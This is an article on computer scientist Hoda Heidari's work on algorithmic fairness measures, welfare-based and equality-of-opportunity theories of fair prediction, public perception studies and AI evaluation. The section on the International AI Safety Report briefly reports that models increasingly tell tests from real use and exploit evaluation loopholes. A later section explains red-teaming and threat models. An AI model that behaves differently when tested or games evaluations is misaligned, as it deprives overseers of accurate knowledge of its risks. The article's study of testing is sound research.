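# Hoda Heidari on algorithmic fairness, AI evaluation and red-teaming

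## Heidari's career, public roles and the ideas behind the work

Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who studies the social side of machine learning. Machine learning systems find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. Courts, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use these predictions to help decide how to treat people, and researchers in algorithmic fairness study when those decisions are unjust and how to measure the injustice. Heidari has worked in that field since her postdoctoral years. More recently she has turned to general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, which can perform many kinds of task. She studies how to test whether they do more good than harm.

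In some papers, Heidari and her co-authors draw on political philosophy and welfare economics to work out what a fair prediction would be. In others, they run experiments on how people judge algorithms, or model how people respond to them. In 2024 she co-wrote a review of red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

### Career

Heidari grew up in Iran, where as a teenager she was keen on history, politics and economics and won a medal in the national mathematics olympiad, according to Susie Cribbs's (2022) profile in *The Link*, Carnegie Mellon's computer science magazine. She took a first degree in computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology, then a master's in statistics and a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania. Michael Kearns and Ali Jadbabaie supervised her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Algorithmic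 Market Design Under Social Constraints*, whose title reflects her interest in both mathematics and society.

Heidari then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich with the machine learning researcher Andreas Krause, followed by a second postdoctoral post at Cornell with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and with Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, who study the ethics and law of data technologies. Her research statement from the Cornell period, on the University of Illinois' page *Hoda Heidari*, is a good guide to her later papers. In it she set herself three problems: comparing and combining algorithmic and human decisions, finding measures of fairness that suit their context and draw on the people affected, and understanding the long-term effects of algorithmic decisions on society. The tools she named were theories of distributive justice and experiments with human subjects.

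Heidari joined Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department in the fall of 2020. According to West Virginia University's 2026 biography, *Hoda Heidari*, she is now K&L Gates Career Development Assistant Professor in Ethics and Computational Technologies. She holds the post jointly in the Machine Learning Department and Carnegie Mellon's department for software and societal systems.

Heidari's early work at Carnegie Mellon focused mainly on where unfairness enters a system. Heidari treats a machine learning tool as a pipeline. Its builders first decide whether a prediction is the right answer to the problem. Then they inspect and clean the data, fit a statistical model, test it, put it to use and watch for unintended effects. Each stage involves a value judgment, such as whether the tool will advise a person or decide alone. "We need to recognize our power and wield it responsibly," Heidari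 said of technologists. According to Cribbs, the pipeline view helps diagnose unfairness. An unfair prediction may come from poor data or from a type of model that misses how patterns differ between parts of the population, and these faults need different repairs.

The largest grant listed in Carnegie Mellon University's expert profile of Hoda Heidari is $600,000 from a fairness programme that the US National Science Foundation runs with Amazon. It funds work on education, criminal justice, and health and human services. The accounting and consulting firm PwC gave $300,000 for research on robust and fair AI in changing environments. Meta and J. P. Morgan have also supported Heidari's work. Amazon and Meta build general-purpose AI, which is relevant to what Heidari and co-authors write about how companies test their products.

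Heidari's stated focus has changed over time. The Cornell biography lists fairness and explainability (giving understandable reasons for a model's output), while the older Carnegie Mellon pages list fairness and accountability. By 2026, the West Virginia University biography describes her current focus as evaluating the risks and benefits of general-purpose AI, as part of a larger aim to build a robust system for governing the technology.

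That move reflects a real difficulty in applying fairness measures to language models. A fairness measure assesses a particular decision, such as who gets a loan, but a language model isn't limited to a single decision. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers broadly agree fairness depends on context, yet general-purpose AI by definition serves many contexts. Their answer, which is not Heidari's, is to specify the steps that the companies supplying a system and those deploying it should each follow, rather than prescribe fair outcomes. Disclosure and evaluation are central to this approach, so researchers who start from fairness also need good tests.

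Heidari also comments on policy. When a Pittsburgh radio station asked her about Governor Josh Shapiro's wish to regulate AI chatbots in Pennsylvania, she said that people could agree on the broad goals but that someone still had to work out whether some of them were attainable. She has been similarly cautious about inviting the public to help design AI systems. At an event on AI in city government, she said that designers often seek input from communities they have no relationship with yet, and that building the relationship is the harder part.

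### The Responsible AI Initiative

Carnegie Mellon launched its Responsible AI Initiative in April 2022. The Block Center for Technology and Society, a policy centre at the university, hosts the initiative. It grew out of conversations among three faculty members who had won awards from the fairness programme run by the National Science Foundation and Amazon. The first faculty leaders were Heidari, Jodi Forlizzi, who studies how people work with computers, and Rayid Ghani, who builds machine learning systems for governments and nonprofits.

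Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* lists four parts to the initiative's purpose: bringing research into policy, working with local communities, education, and partnerships with outside organisations. Heidari led a team trying to turn the fairness goals of public policy into measures that a computer can calculate and developers can apply from data collection to the finished application.

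Much of the initiative's visible output has been events and small grants. In July 2023 it held a workshop with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, on putting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice. Its guidelines are voluntary and general enough that an organisation has to work out what following them involves. The Block Center then offered faculty teams money for projects that came out of the workshop. Heidari, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, wanted the projects to focus on specific uses and address risks such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency.

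On February 23, 2024, the initiative brought experts together again to help NIST develop guidelines on red-teaming for generative AI, and Carnegie Mellon University published videos and a white paper from the meeting. The initiative also teaches an "AI 101" programme for labour unions, journalists and government staff. In *Responsible AI*, the university says these activities have significantly influenced policy, but it doesn't link that influence to a particular law or rule.

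Heidari co-founded the initiative and co-led it until 2025. Several of the university's pages still list her as a current co-lead, but the 2026 biography gives 2025 as the end date, and Ghani now also describes the role of co-founder and co-lead in the past tense. Heidari still co-chairs a separate programme, the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies, with the philosopher Alex John London. That programme funds doctoral fellowships, and in April 2024 it co-organised a conference in Washington on evaluating generative AI, subtitled "the Good, the Bad, and the Hype".

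### The International AI Safety Report

Heidari's most prominent public role so far has been as one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments commissioned the report at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and the British government funds a secretariat inside its AI Security Institute.

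The chair and a group of independent writers decide the content. Around 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback but has no veto. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a combined draft, and the writers incorporated their comments where they thought it appropriate. The writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

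Heidari was in the writing group for the interim edition of the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, and for the first full edition (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025. She is not among the contributors to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. Carnegie Mellon's contributors to that edition were Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as a writer, and Vincent Conitzer, as a senior adviser. The 2026 edition is also narrower. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

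The 2024 writers were already cautious about testing. They described the usual method, trying a model on various inputs, as spot checks that often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were using the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

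None of this counts as Heidari's personal opinion. The 2024 and 2026 editions both carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing group, the chair, or the governments behind it.

### Red-teaming and threat models

Red-teaming began in American military exercises during the Cold War, in which a "red" team played the Soviet side against a "blue" American team. Computer security specialists took up the idea, and organisations began paying people to break into their networks before real intruders did. In AI, a red team might be experts, members of the public or another AI system. It typically writes prompts to try to get a language model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse.

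Red-teaming is attractive because it is flexible. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks, whereas a red team can notice a weakness and follow it up. This flexibility also makes the results hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results can change with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use, and that finding no problem does not show that the risk is low. Heidari did not help write the 2026 edition, but it still cites her 2024 review with Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Zachary Lipton for doubts about whether red-teaming gives reliable and repeatable results.

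A red team needs a threat model, which is a statement of which harm it is testing for, who might cause it and with what resources. For a bank's customer service chatbot, one threat model is an outsider with an ordinary account and a few hours who wants other customers' details. Another is an honest customer who follows bad advice about a mortgage. A team that spends a week on the first will learn very little about the second, so if the bank says only that it "red-teamed" its chatbot, readers can't tell which of these it tested for.

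### Three measures of group fairness, and why they conflict

Fairness research had its own measurement problems well before general-purpose AI. Suppose a lender uses a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, to predict which applicants will repay a loan. A positive prediction means "will repay". There are three common ways to check whether the classifier treats two groups of applicants equally.

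- **Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, holds when the share of people who get a given prediction is the same in every group. Here, equal shares of both groups get a yes.
- **Equality of odds** holds when the false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default but get a yes. The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay but get a no.
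- **Predictive value parity** holds when, among people given the same prediction, the share for whom it proves true is the same in every group. A yes is then equally trustworthy whichever group the applicant comes from.

A group long excluded from credit may care most about the first of these, an applicant who would repay about the second, and a loan officer who has to act on the prediction about the third. Ideally, all three would hold at once.

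Suppose 50 of the 100 people in Group A would repay, and 20 of the 100 in Group B. In both groups, the classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay (the true positive rate) and wrongly approves 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and get a yes | 40 | 16 |
| Would default and get a yes | 10 | 16 |
| Everyone who gets a yes | 50 | 32 |
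| Share of yeses that prove right | 80% | 50% |

Equality of odds holds because the error rates are the same in both groups. Demographic parity fails because 50 people in Group A get a yes, compared with 32 in Group B. Predictive value parity also fails, because a yes is right four times out of five in Group A but only half the time in Group B.

The conflict does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of the group that gets a yes is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the share of those yeses that prove right is *pt* divided by that sum. With *t* and *f* fixed, the first share changes with *p* unless *t* equals *f*, which would make the prediction uninformative. The second changes with *p* unless the classifier never wrongly says yes. Likewise, the share of noes that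 prove right changes with *p* unless the classifier never wrongly says no. So when groups repay at different rates, a useful classifier can satisfy both equality of odds and predictive value parity only if it makes no mistakes. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity, because it would say yes to 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B. Kleinberg, one of Heidari's hosts at Cornell, proved a version of this impossibility result for risk scores in 2016 with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

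Attempts to fix this unfairness create another. If the lender cuts Group B's wrong yeses from 16 to 4 without losing any right ones, 80% of yeses in both groups go to people who will repay. But someone who would default then has a 20% chance of getting a loan in Group A and a 5% chance in Group B. If the lender instead gives 50 yeses to each group, at least 30 of Group B's go to people who will default, because only 20 people in that group would repay. Group B's false positive rate is then at least 37.5%.

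How much this matters depends on how far apart the groups' rates are. If 45 people in Group B would repay instead of 20, the original classifier approves 47 of them, and about 77% of those would repay, which is close enough to Group A that many lenders would not worry. The recorded rates may also be wrong or reflect past injustice. Arrest records, for example, show whom the police arrested, which is not the same as who committed a crime. But better records would not remove the conflict unless they showed the groups to be alike. Someone still has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and that is a moral choice, which is why Heidari and co-authors turned to political philosophy.

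## Two theories of what makes an algorithm fair

Heidari and her co-authors have given two answers to that moral question. The first is to judge a model by how well off it leaves the people it makes predictions about. The second is to decide what people should be held responsible for, and to require equal prospects only among people who are alike in those respects.

### Choosing a model behind the veil of ignorance

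Most fairness measures check whether people or groups get equal amounts of something, so a model that treats everyone equally badly can pass. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure that also depends on how much people get. Whoever is choosing a model imagines being one of the people it will affect, without knowing which one. The fairest model is the one they would pick from behind this "veil of ignorance", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

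They measure this with a benefit function, which compares a person's prediction with the outcome recorded as true for them. Higher predictions are better for the person. If the prediction is a quantity such as a salary, the benefit is ŷ − *y* + 1, where ŷ is the prediction and *y* the recorded outcome, so a benefit of 1 means the two match. For yes-or-no predictions in their experiments, the benefit is 0 for someone wrongly refused, 1 for anyone classified correctly and 1.5 for someone wrongly approved.

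They then convert each benefit *b* into a utility, *b*^α, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 this is the square root, so raising a benefit from 0.5 to 0.6 adds more utility than raising it from 1.2 to 1.3. A chooser who might turn out to be anyone therefore has a reason to avoid models that leave some people with very little, and a smaller α makes the chooser more cautious. They score the model by its social welfare, which is the average utility.

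The power function has a justification in economics. Suppose a ranking of benefit distributions places a distribution higher when everyone gains, doesn't depend on who receives which benefit or on people whose benefit stays the same, and doesn't change when every benefit doubles or halves. If the ranking also has no sudden jumps, it must come from a single family of formulas, which add up powers or logarithms of the benefits. Keeping α between 0 and 1 adds a preference for equality, because moving a little benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one then always raises the score.

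The paper's main example compares four models that each affect five people.

| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Average utility at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 |

A ranks above B and C ranks above D because, when two models have the same average benefit, the more equal one ranks higher. But D ranks above A, even though A is perfectly equal, because four of the five people gain at least 0.1 under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. Judged by inequality alone, A would rank above D.

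### Training a model with a welfare floor

Designers can use the same score to train a model. Heidari and colleagues look for the model with the smallest prediction error among those whose average utility is at least τ, a minimum that the designer sets.

For linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of a person's features, this problem is convex. The squared error forms a bowl when plotted against the weights. The benefit rises linearly with the prediction, and *b*^α curves downwards, so any blend of two sets of weights that meet the floor also meets it. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill within the permitted region will therefore reach the best solution.

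Classification is harder because a yes-or-no answer jumps from one value to the other. Heidari and colleagues replace the answer with the underlying score, divided by a constant, and fix the length of the weight vector at 1. Fixing the length makes the problem non-convex again, since the midpoint between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. The guarantee of an exact solution therefore holds for their regression method but not for the classifier as they set it up.

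They used two datasets. The COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled, covers 5,278 Black and white defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The Crime and Communities data covers 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict violent crime per head. They flipped the labels in both so that a higher prediction was better to receive.

A higher floor or a smaller α reduced accuracy, as expected. Inequality in benefits fell steadily as the floor rose. In the COMPAS data, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between racial groups also fell steadily, eventually reaching zero. In the crime data, the corresponding gap in over-predictions shrank but never closed. The gap in average predictions between the two groups of neighbourhoods, the regression counterpart of demographic parity, narrowed and then widened.

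The model meets a high floor largely by adding the same amount to everyone's prediction, which makes these results look less impressive. Heidari and colleagues prove that when a linear model fits the data perfectly and τ is above 1, the best solution adds τ^(1/α) − 1 to every prediction. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, everyone's prediction goes up by 0.21, and the difference between any two people's predictions stays the same. In the COMPAS data, error gaps reach zero because nearly everyone gets the favourable answer. The changes are more interesting at lower floors, where, for example, the weight on being male goes from negative to positive as the floor rises.

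They also scored five standard types of classifier on the COMPAS data, and the welfare measure and a measure of inequality ranked them in the same order. But the five had similar average benefits, between 0.89 and 0.97, and in theory the rankings should agree when average benefits are similar. The comparison didn't include a real pair of models like A and D, on which the two measures disagree.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and the limits of the welfare measure

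The veil of ignorance comes from Rawls, but the idea of averaging utilities behind it comes from the economist John Harsanyi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, and the only thing they don't know is which person they are. This chooser maximises expected utility. Rawls withheld far more information from his choosers. He thought that people who can't estimate the odds, and can't revisit the decision, should pick the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule economists call maximin.

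Maximin ranks A above D, because the worst-off person gets 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D. Heidari and colleagues note that their wider family of measures approaches Rawls's maximin rule as α falls towards minus infinity. In this example, though, the ranking switches from D to A only when α falls to about −64. For every value of α between 0 and 1, D ranks higher.

Many people would side with Harsanyi here, since the loss is tiny. But if the worst-off person in D got 0.2 instead of 0.78, D's score at α = 0.5 would be about 0.909, still above A's 0.894, even though that person would have a quarter of what A offers. Someone drawn to the veil because it protects the worst-off may find that hard to accept. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) built a similar measure with a setting that runs from the average person to the worst-off one, and observed that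 the measure remains effectively utilitarian because it still adds up everyone's utility. On the COMPAS and crime data, moving the setting towards Rawls reduced the largest individual error but raised the average error. On three other datasets it did little for the worst-off.

I think the larger problem is what happens without the accuracy objective.

If welfare were the only objective, the best model would give everyone the favourable prediction, which in the COMPAS case means predicting that no defendant will reoffend. Nobody behind this veil would object, because the only people behind it are the defendants, not their possible victims. Heidari and colleagues intend the welfare measure to cover only the interests of the people the model makes predictions about, so the accuracy objective has to account for everyone else's, and τ sets the trade-off between the two. The thought experiment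 offers no way to choose τ. Accuracy isn't a neutral starting point either. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising any unweighted average already takes a position on how to distribute value.

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show how far a welfare approach can diverge from the group measures. Suppose a clinic knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to, and 80% of one group need treatment but only 20% of the other. If patients are well off when they get the right decision, the rule that maximises welfare treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and is right 80% of the time in both. Equality of odds permits only rules that treat both groups at the same rate, and every such rule is right 50% of the time on average across the two groups.

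Liang and Lu prove that for any welfare-maximiser of this kind, and any designer who maximises accuracy under a standard group constraint, there is some population where the two choose differently. The two can agree on other populations, for instance when both groups need treatment equally often. The proof assumes that different decisions are better for different people, as with sick and healthy patients. Heidari's benefit function doesn't fit that assumption because it makes the favourable prediction better for everyone. Giving everyone that prediction maximises welfare and satisfies equality of odds, so in her setting the conflict arises only when accuracy also matters.

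### Equality of opportunity

The welfare measure equates a person's recorded outcome with what they deserve. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) drop that assumption in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* and borrow from economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models divide the influences on a person's life into circumstance and effort. Circumstance covers whatever a person shouldn't be held responsible for, such as their race or their parents' wealth. Effort covers everything else, including things that aren't effort in the ordinary sense.

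A person's effort-based utility is what they should receive based only on the factors they are accountable for. Their advantage is what they actually receive minus that amount. If an employee's education and experience merit a salary of $60,000 and an algorithm sets the salary at $55,000, the advantage is −$5,000. Any model that makes mistakes creates such advantages and disadvantages. Equality of opportunity requires that equally deserving people have the same chances of each, whatever their circumstances.

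The two theories use different tests for who is equally deserving. Suppose an employer treats years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian test compares the years directly, so Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. The luck egalitarian test, which Heidari and colleagues take from the economist John Roemer, compares each person's rank within their own gender. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same prospects. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may get a worse job than Alice despite having the same years of education.

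Roemer argues that if women as a group get less education, no individual woman is responsible for that. This is a good argument when discrimination explains the difference, but a weaker one when the groups' members chose differently, because ranking people within their own group removes the whole difference whatever caused it.

The Rawlsian label also needs care, because *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) stresses that Rawls was concerned with people's chances to develop their talents from childhood onward. A hiring algorithm is used long after childhood, and treating two applicants with the same education equally does nothing for the person who never had a chance to get that education.

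### The moral assumptions behind the group measures

With these definitions, the common group measures become special cases of equality of opportunity. In lending, for example, one can assume that people who would repay deserve a loan and people who would default do not. An applicant then deserves the true label *Y* (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting) and gets the prediction *Ŷ*, and their advantage is *Ŷ* − *Y*.

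Among applicants who would repay, the advantage is 0 if they are approved and −1 if they are rejected. Each group therefore has the same chances of these two results when the groups have equal false negative rates. Among applicants who would default, the advantage is 1 if they are approved and 0 if they are rejected, so the same reasoning requires equal false positive rates. Together, the two conditions are equality of odds. The converse also holds, so equality of odds and Rawlsian equality of opportunity are equivalent under these assumptions.

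Changing the assumptions produces the other measures.

| Measure | What a person should receive | What a person actually receives | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of odds | The true label | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | The true label | Luck egalitarian |

Equality of odds is therefore appropriate only if everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice, in which case equality of odds perpetuates it.

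Demographic parity assumes that everyone deserves the same. The paper illustrates this with an invasive medical examination, which helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. The example doesn't fit very well, because these patients care about getting the right decision for their condition, but demographic parity compares only the share of each group that is examined. Other researchers also disagree about which moral idea demographic parity expresses. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) reports that some connect it with equality of opportunity and others with a simpler egalitarianism.

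Predictive value parity needs the least intuitive assumptions, which are that people are accountable for the prediction itself and that the true outcome is what benefits them. Heidari and colleagues defend the first with the example of drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, although only some of them crash and luck decides which. Both assumptions hold in their example of an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an oral exam. Students are responsible for how they studied, and they benefit from passing, while those who fail must wait a year.

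The proof for predictive value parity has a weak step. Luck egalitarianism compares people at the same rank in their own group, and the proof treats "yes" and "no" as the only two ranks. If 50% of one group and 32% of another get a yes, a person 40% of the way down from the top gets a yes in the first group and a no in the second. Ranking by percentile would compare these two people, but predictive value parity never does.

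Heidari and colleagues use the framework to reinterpret the result that equality of odds and predictive value parity generally can't both hold. They argue that the two measures rest on different views of what people deserve, and that usually at most one of those views is right in a given setting, so there is no moral reason to demand both measures. If neither view is right, the argument supports neither measure. This helps narrow the dispute, but the parties still have to agree on which view is right. A borrower who would have repaid may say that repayment is what counts, while a lender may say that applicants should answer for the risk they present.

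### A measure based on the worst-off group

The second half of the paper proposes a new measure for predictions that go beyond yes or no, where equalising prospects at every rank is too demanding. Heidari and colleagues calculate each group's average utility and score the model by the lowest. Training raises that average while keeping the prediction error under a limit. The measure is practical, but it no longer compares equally deserving people, so a group's average can rise while its most deserving members do worse.

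They tested it on the Crime and Communities data, comparing majority-white neighbourhoods with the rest. They set the utility of a majority-white neighbourhood at 1 + 0.5ŷ*y* − 0.5ŷ and that of any other at 1 + 3ŷ*y* + 2ŷ − *y*, where *y* is the actual outcome, ŷ is the predicted outcome, and higher values mean less crime. They compared it with a method based on their welfare paper, which raises predictions as far as the error limit allows. That method quickly closed the gaps in over- and under-prediction between the groups, but did very badly on the average utility of the worst-off group. They conclude that using the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating consequences" for the disadvantaged.

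The formulas don't support that as a reader would expect. When predictions are accurate, a majority-white neighbourhood has a utility between 0.875 and 1 and any other neighbourhood has at least 1, so the majority-white group is the worst off. The formulas also make a higher prediction useless or harmful to that group, so a method that raises everyone's predictions is bound to score badly. Heidari and colleagues say they made up the utilities for illustration. The experiment shows that the choice of measure can matter a great deal under some assumptions, but it is not evidence about real neighbourhoods.

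### Who decides what people are accountable for

The framework depends on someone first sorting people's features into those they should be held responsible for and those they shouldn't. Heidari and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about this sorting. They leave it to stakeholders and domain experts, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies decide it democratically.

Suppose a loan applicant missed several payments during a serious illness. One lender may hold the applicant responsible for the missed payments and another may treat them as bad luck, so they would disagree about whether refusing the loan was fair. Even lenders who agree on which factors are the applicant's responsibility would have to decide how much each one counts, because nobody can observe effort-based utility directly.

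Heidari returned to the problem with two philosophers in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2024). They call a decision rule unfair when people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm because of traits such as race. Working from an earlier version of the principle, Baumann and Heitz (2022) point out in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* that the justification could be need or merit as well as accountability. That makes the principle easier to apply to welfare payments, for example, since few people think effort alone should decide who gets them. An agency still has to choose a justification first, and an agency that chooses need will judge the same algorithm differently from one that chooses past contributions.

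## How people judge, respond to and work with algorithms

If choosing a fairness measure is a moral choice, one way to make it is to ask the public. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which measure comes closest to ordinary people's judgement. They recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for each of two scenarios: an algorithm predicting which defendants will commit another crime, and one predicting which patients are at risk of skin cancer.

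### Matching people to measures

Each test showed participants the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with predictions for them from two algorithms with the same overall accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why.

Suppose the ten people are five women, one of whom reoffends, and five men, three of whom do.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
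|---|---|---|
| Women predicted to reoffend | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Men predicted to reoffend | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Female reoffenders missed | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Male reoffenders missed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong predictions about women | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong predictions about men | 1 | 2 |

A participant who judges by demographic parity will say Algorithm 2 is more discriminatory, while one who compares false negative rates will say Algorithm 1 is. A participant who compares the number of mistakes in each group will also choose Algorithm 2, so distinguishing that participant from the one who uses demographic parity takes another test.

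Srivastava and colleagues had 9,262 possible tests to choose from. In simulations, it took at least 600 randomly selected tests to identify the measure a participant was following, far more than anyone would complete. They therefore chose each test based on the participant's previous answers. Their method starts by treating four measures as equally likely. After each answer, it raises the probability of the measures that fit the answer, allowing for some mistakes, and then selects the test that should best distinguish between the measures that remain likely. This takes about 20 tests, the limit for each participant.

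The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. They expected most people to want equal false positive and false negative rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. They also expected people to care more about accuracy, relative to equality, when the stakes were high.

The first two hypotheses failed. The table shows the share of participants whom the method matched to each measure with more than 80% probability. The last two columns come from a rerun with 50 people per scenario. The rerun dropped demographic parity and added two other measures.

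| What should be equal across groups | Crime | Cancer | Crime, rerun | Cancer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive (demographic parity) | 80% | 73% | not offered | not offered |
| Overall error rate | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| False positive rate | not offered | not offered | 32% | 18% |
| Share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
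| Share of negative predictions that are wrong | not offered | not offered | 0% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Demographic parity was the clear winner in both scenarios, and Srivastava and colleagues take the many unmatched participants in the rerun as further support for it. The rerun also shows how much the list of options matters. The original list left out false positive rates, even though the first hypothesis mentioned them. When the rerun included them, half the participants in the crime scenario matched either false positive or false negative rates, and equal error rates became the most common match in the cancer scenario. This is roughly the pattern the researchers first expected.

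Demographic parity is also the easiest of these measures to see, because a participant only has to count the positive predictions and can ignore the true outcomes. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a version that calculated each measure for them. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The paper wrongly calls both results a majority. The samples are small, but ease of counting may well account for part of the cancer result.

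A separate survey supported the third hypothesis. It offered three algorithms, ranging from one that was right for 89% of women and 99% of men to one that was right for 86% of both. People favoured accuracy more when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and more when it affected prison sentences than when it affected bail. However, the algorithm with equal accuracy was worse for both women and men than the most accurate one. Someone who cared only about women would also have rejected it, so the survey doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up to help the worse-off group.

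### Whether lay judgement can settle the question

The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. About three-quarters called themselves liberal, compared with a third of the population. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by race, gender, age, education or politics, but only 12% of the sample was African-American, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Participants also had no personal stake in the outcome.

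Personal experience and politics seem to affect what people consider fair. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans whether it was fair for a bail algorithm to use facts such as a defendant's age or criminal record. People on the left and right ranked these facts in a similar order, but those on the left thought it less fair to use any of them. People with related experience, such as having attended a bail hearing, also judged differently from those without it.

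Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, meaning that it records what people think about fairness, not what they ought to think. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that it still rests on moral assumptions, namely that people are good judges of fairness and that their views are similar enough to generalise about. Cooper argues that people may be quite unfair, and gives affirmative action, on which Americans disagree bitterly, as a counterexample to the second assumption. Cooper also suggests that the people an algorithm affects most should perhaps have more say than the general public.

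The first objection is strong. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate measure is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness, but no survey could establish that, because a majority might be content with a rule that harms a minority. The second objection is weaker against the method, since each participant was matched to a measure separately and the results could have shown wide disagreement. It is stronger against the conclusion that one measure captures "people's perception of fairness", because later studies have found much less agreement.

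*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring and awards. Americans and Japanese most often wanted qualified people to have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Chinese respondents leaned towards equality of odds, and French respondents towards selecting equal numbers from each group, regardless of group size. Demographic parity wasn't the overall favourite in any country. But the analysis kept only those who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, which left 284 Americans and 241 French people. The scenarios also differed from those of 2019, so the survey doesn't show that Americans would now judge a crime prediction tool differently.

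In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), lay participants preferred equal accuracy across groups, as the 2019 team had expected for medicine.

Background information can also change people's judgments of fairness. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, told 85 people, most of them with some technical training, how accurate a cancer model was when trained separately on each of two racial groups. If the accuracies were equal or unknown, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both groups. If they were, for example, 88% and 78%, participants tended to rate a system that kept those figures as fairer than one that was 88% accurate for both groups. This is surprising because the second system would help one group without reducing accuracy for the other.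 Perhaps some participants thought the gap reflected how hard the task was and distrusted a system that removed it. Participants in the 2019 study had no such information about why the groups differed.

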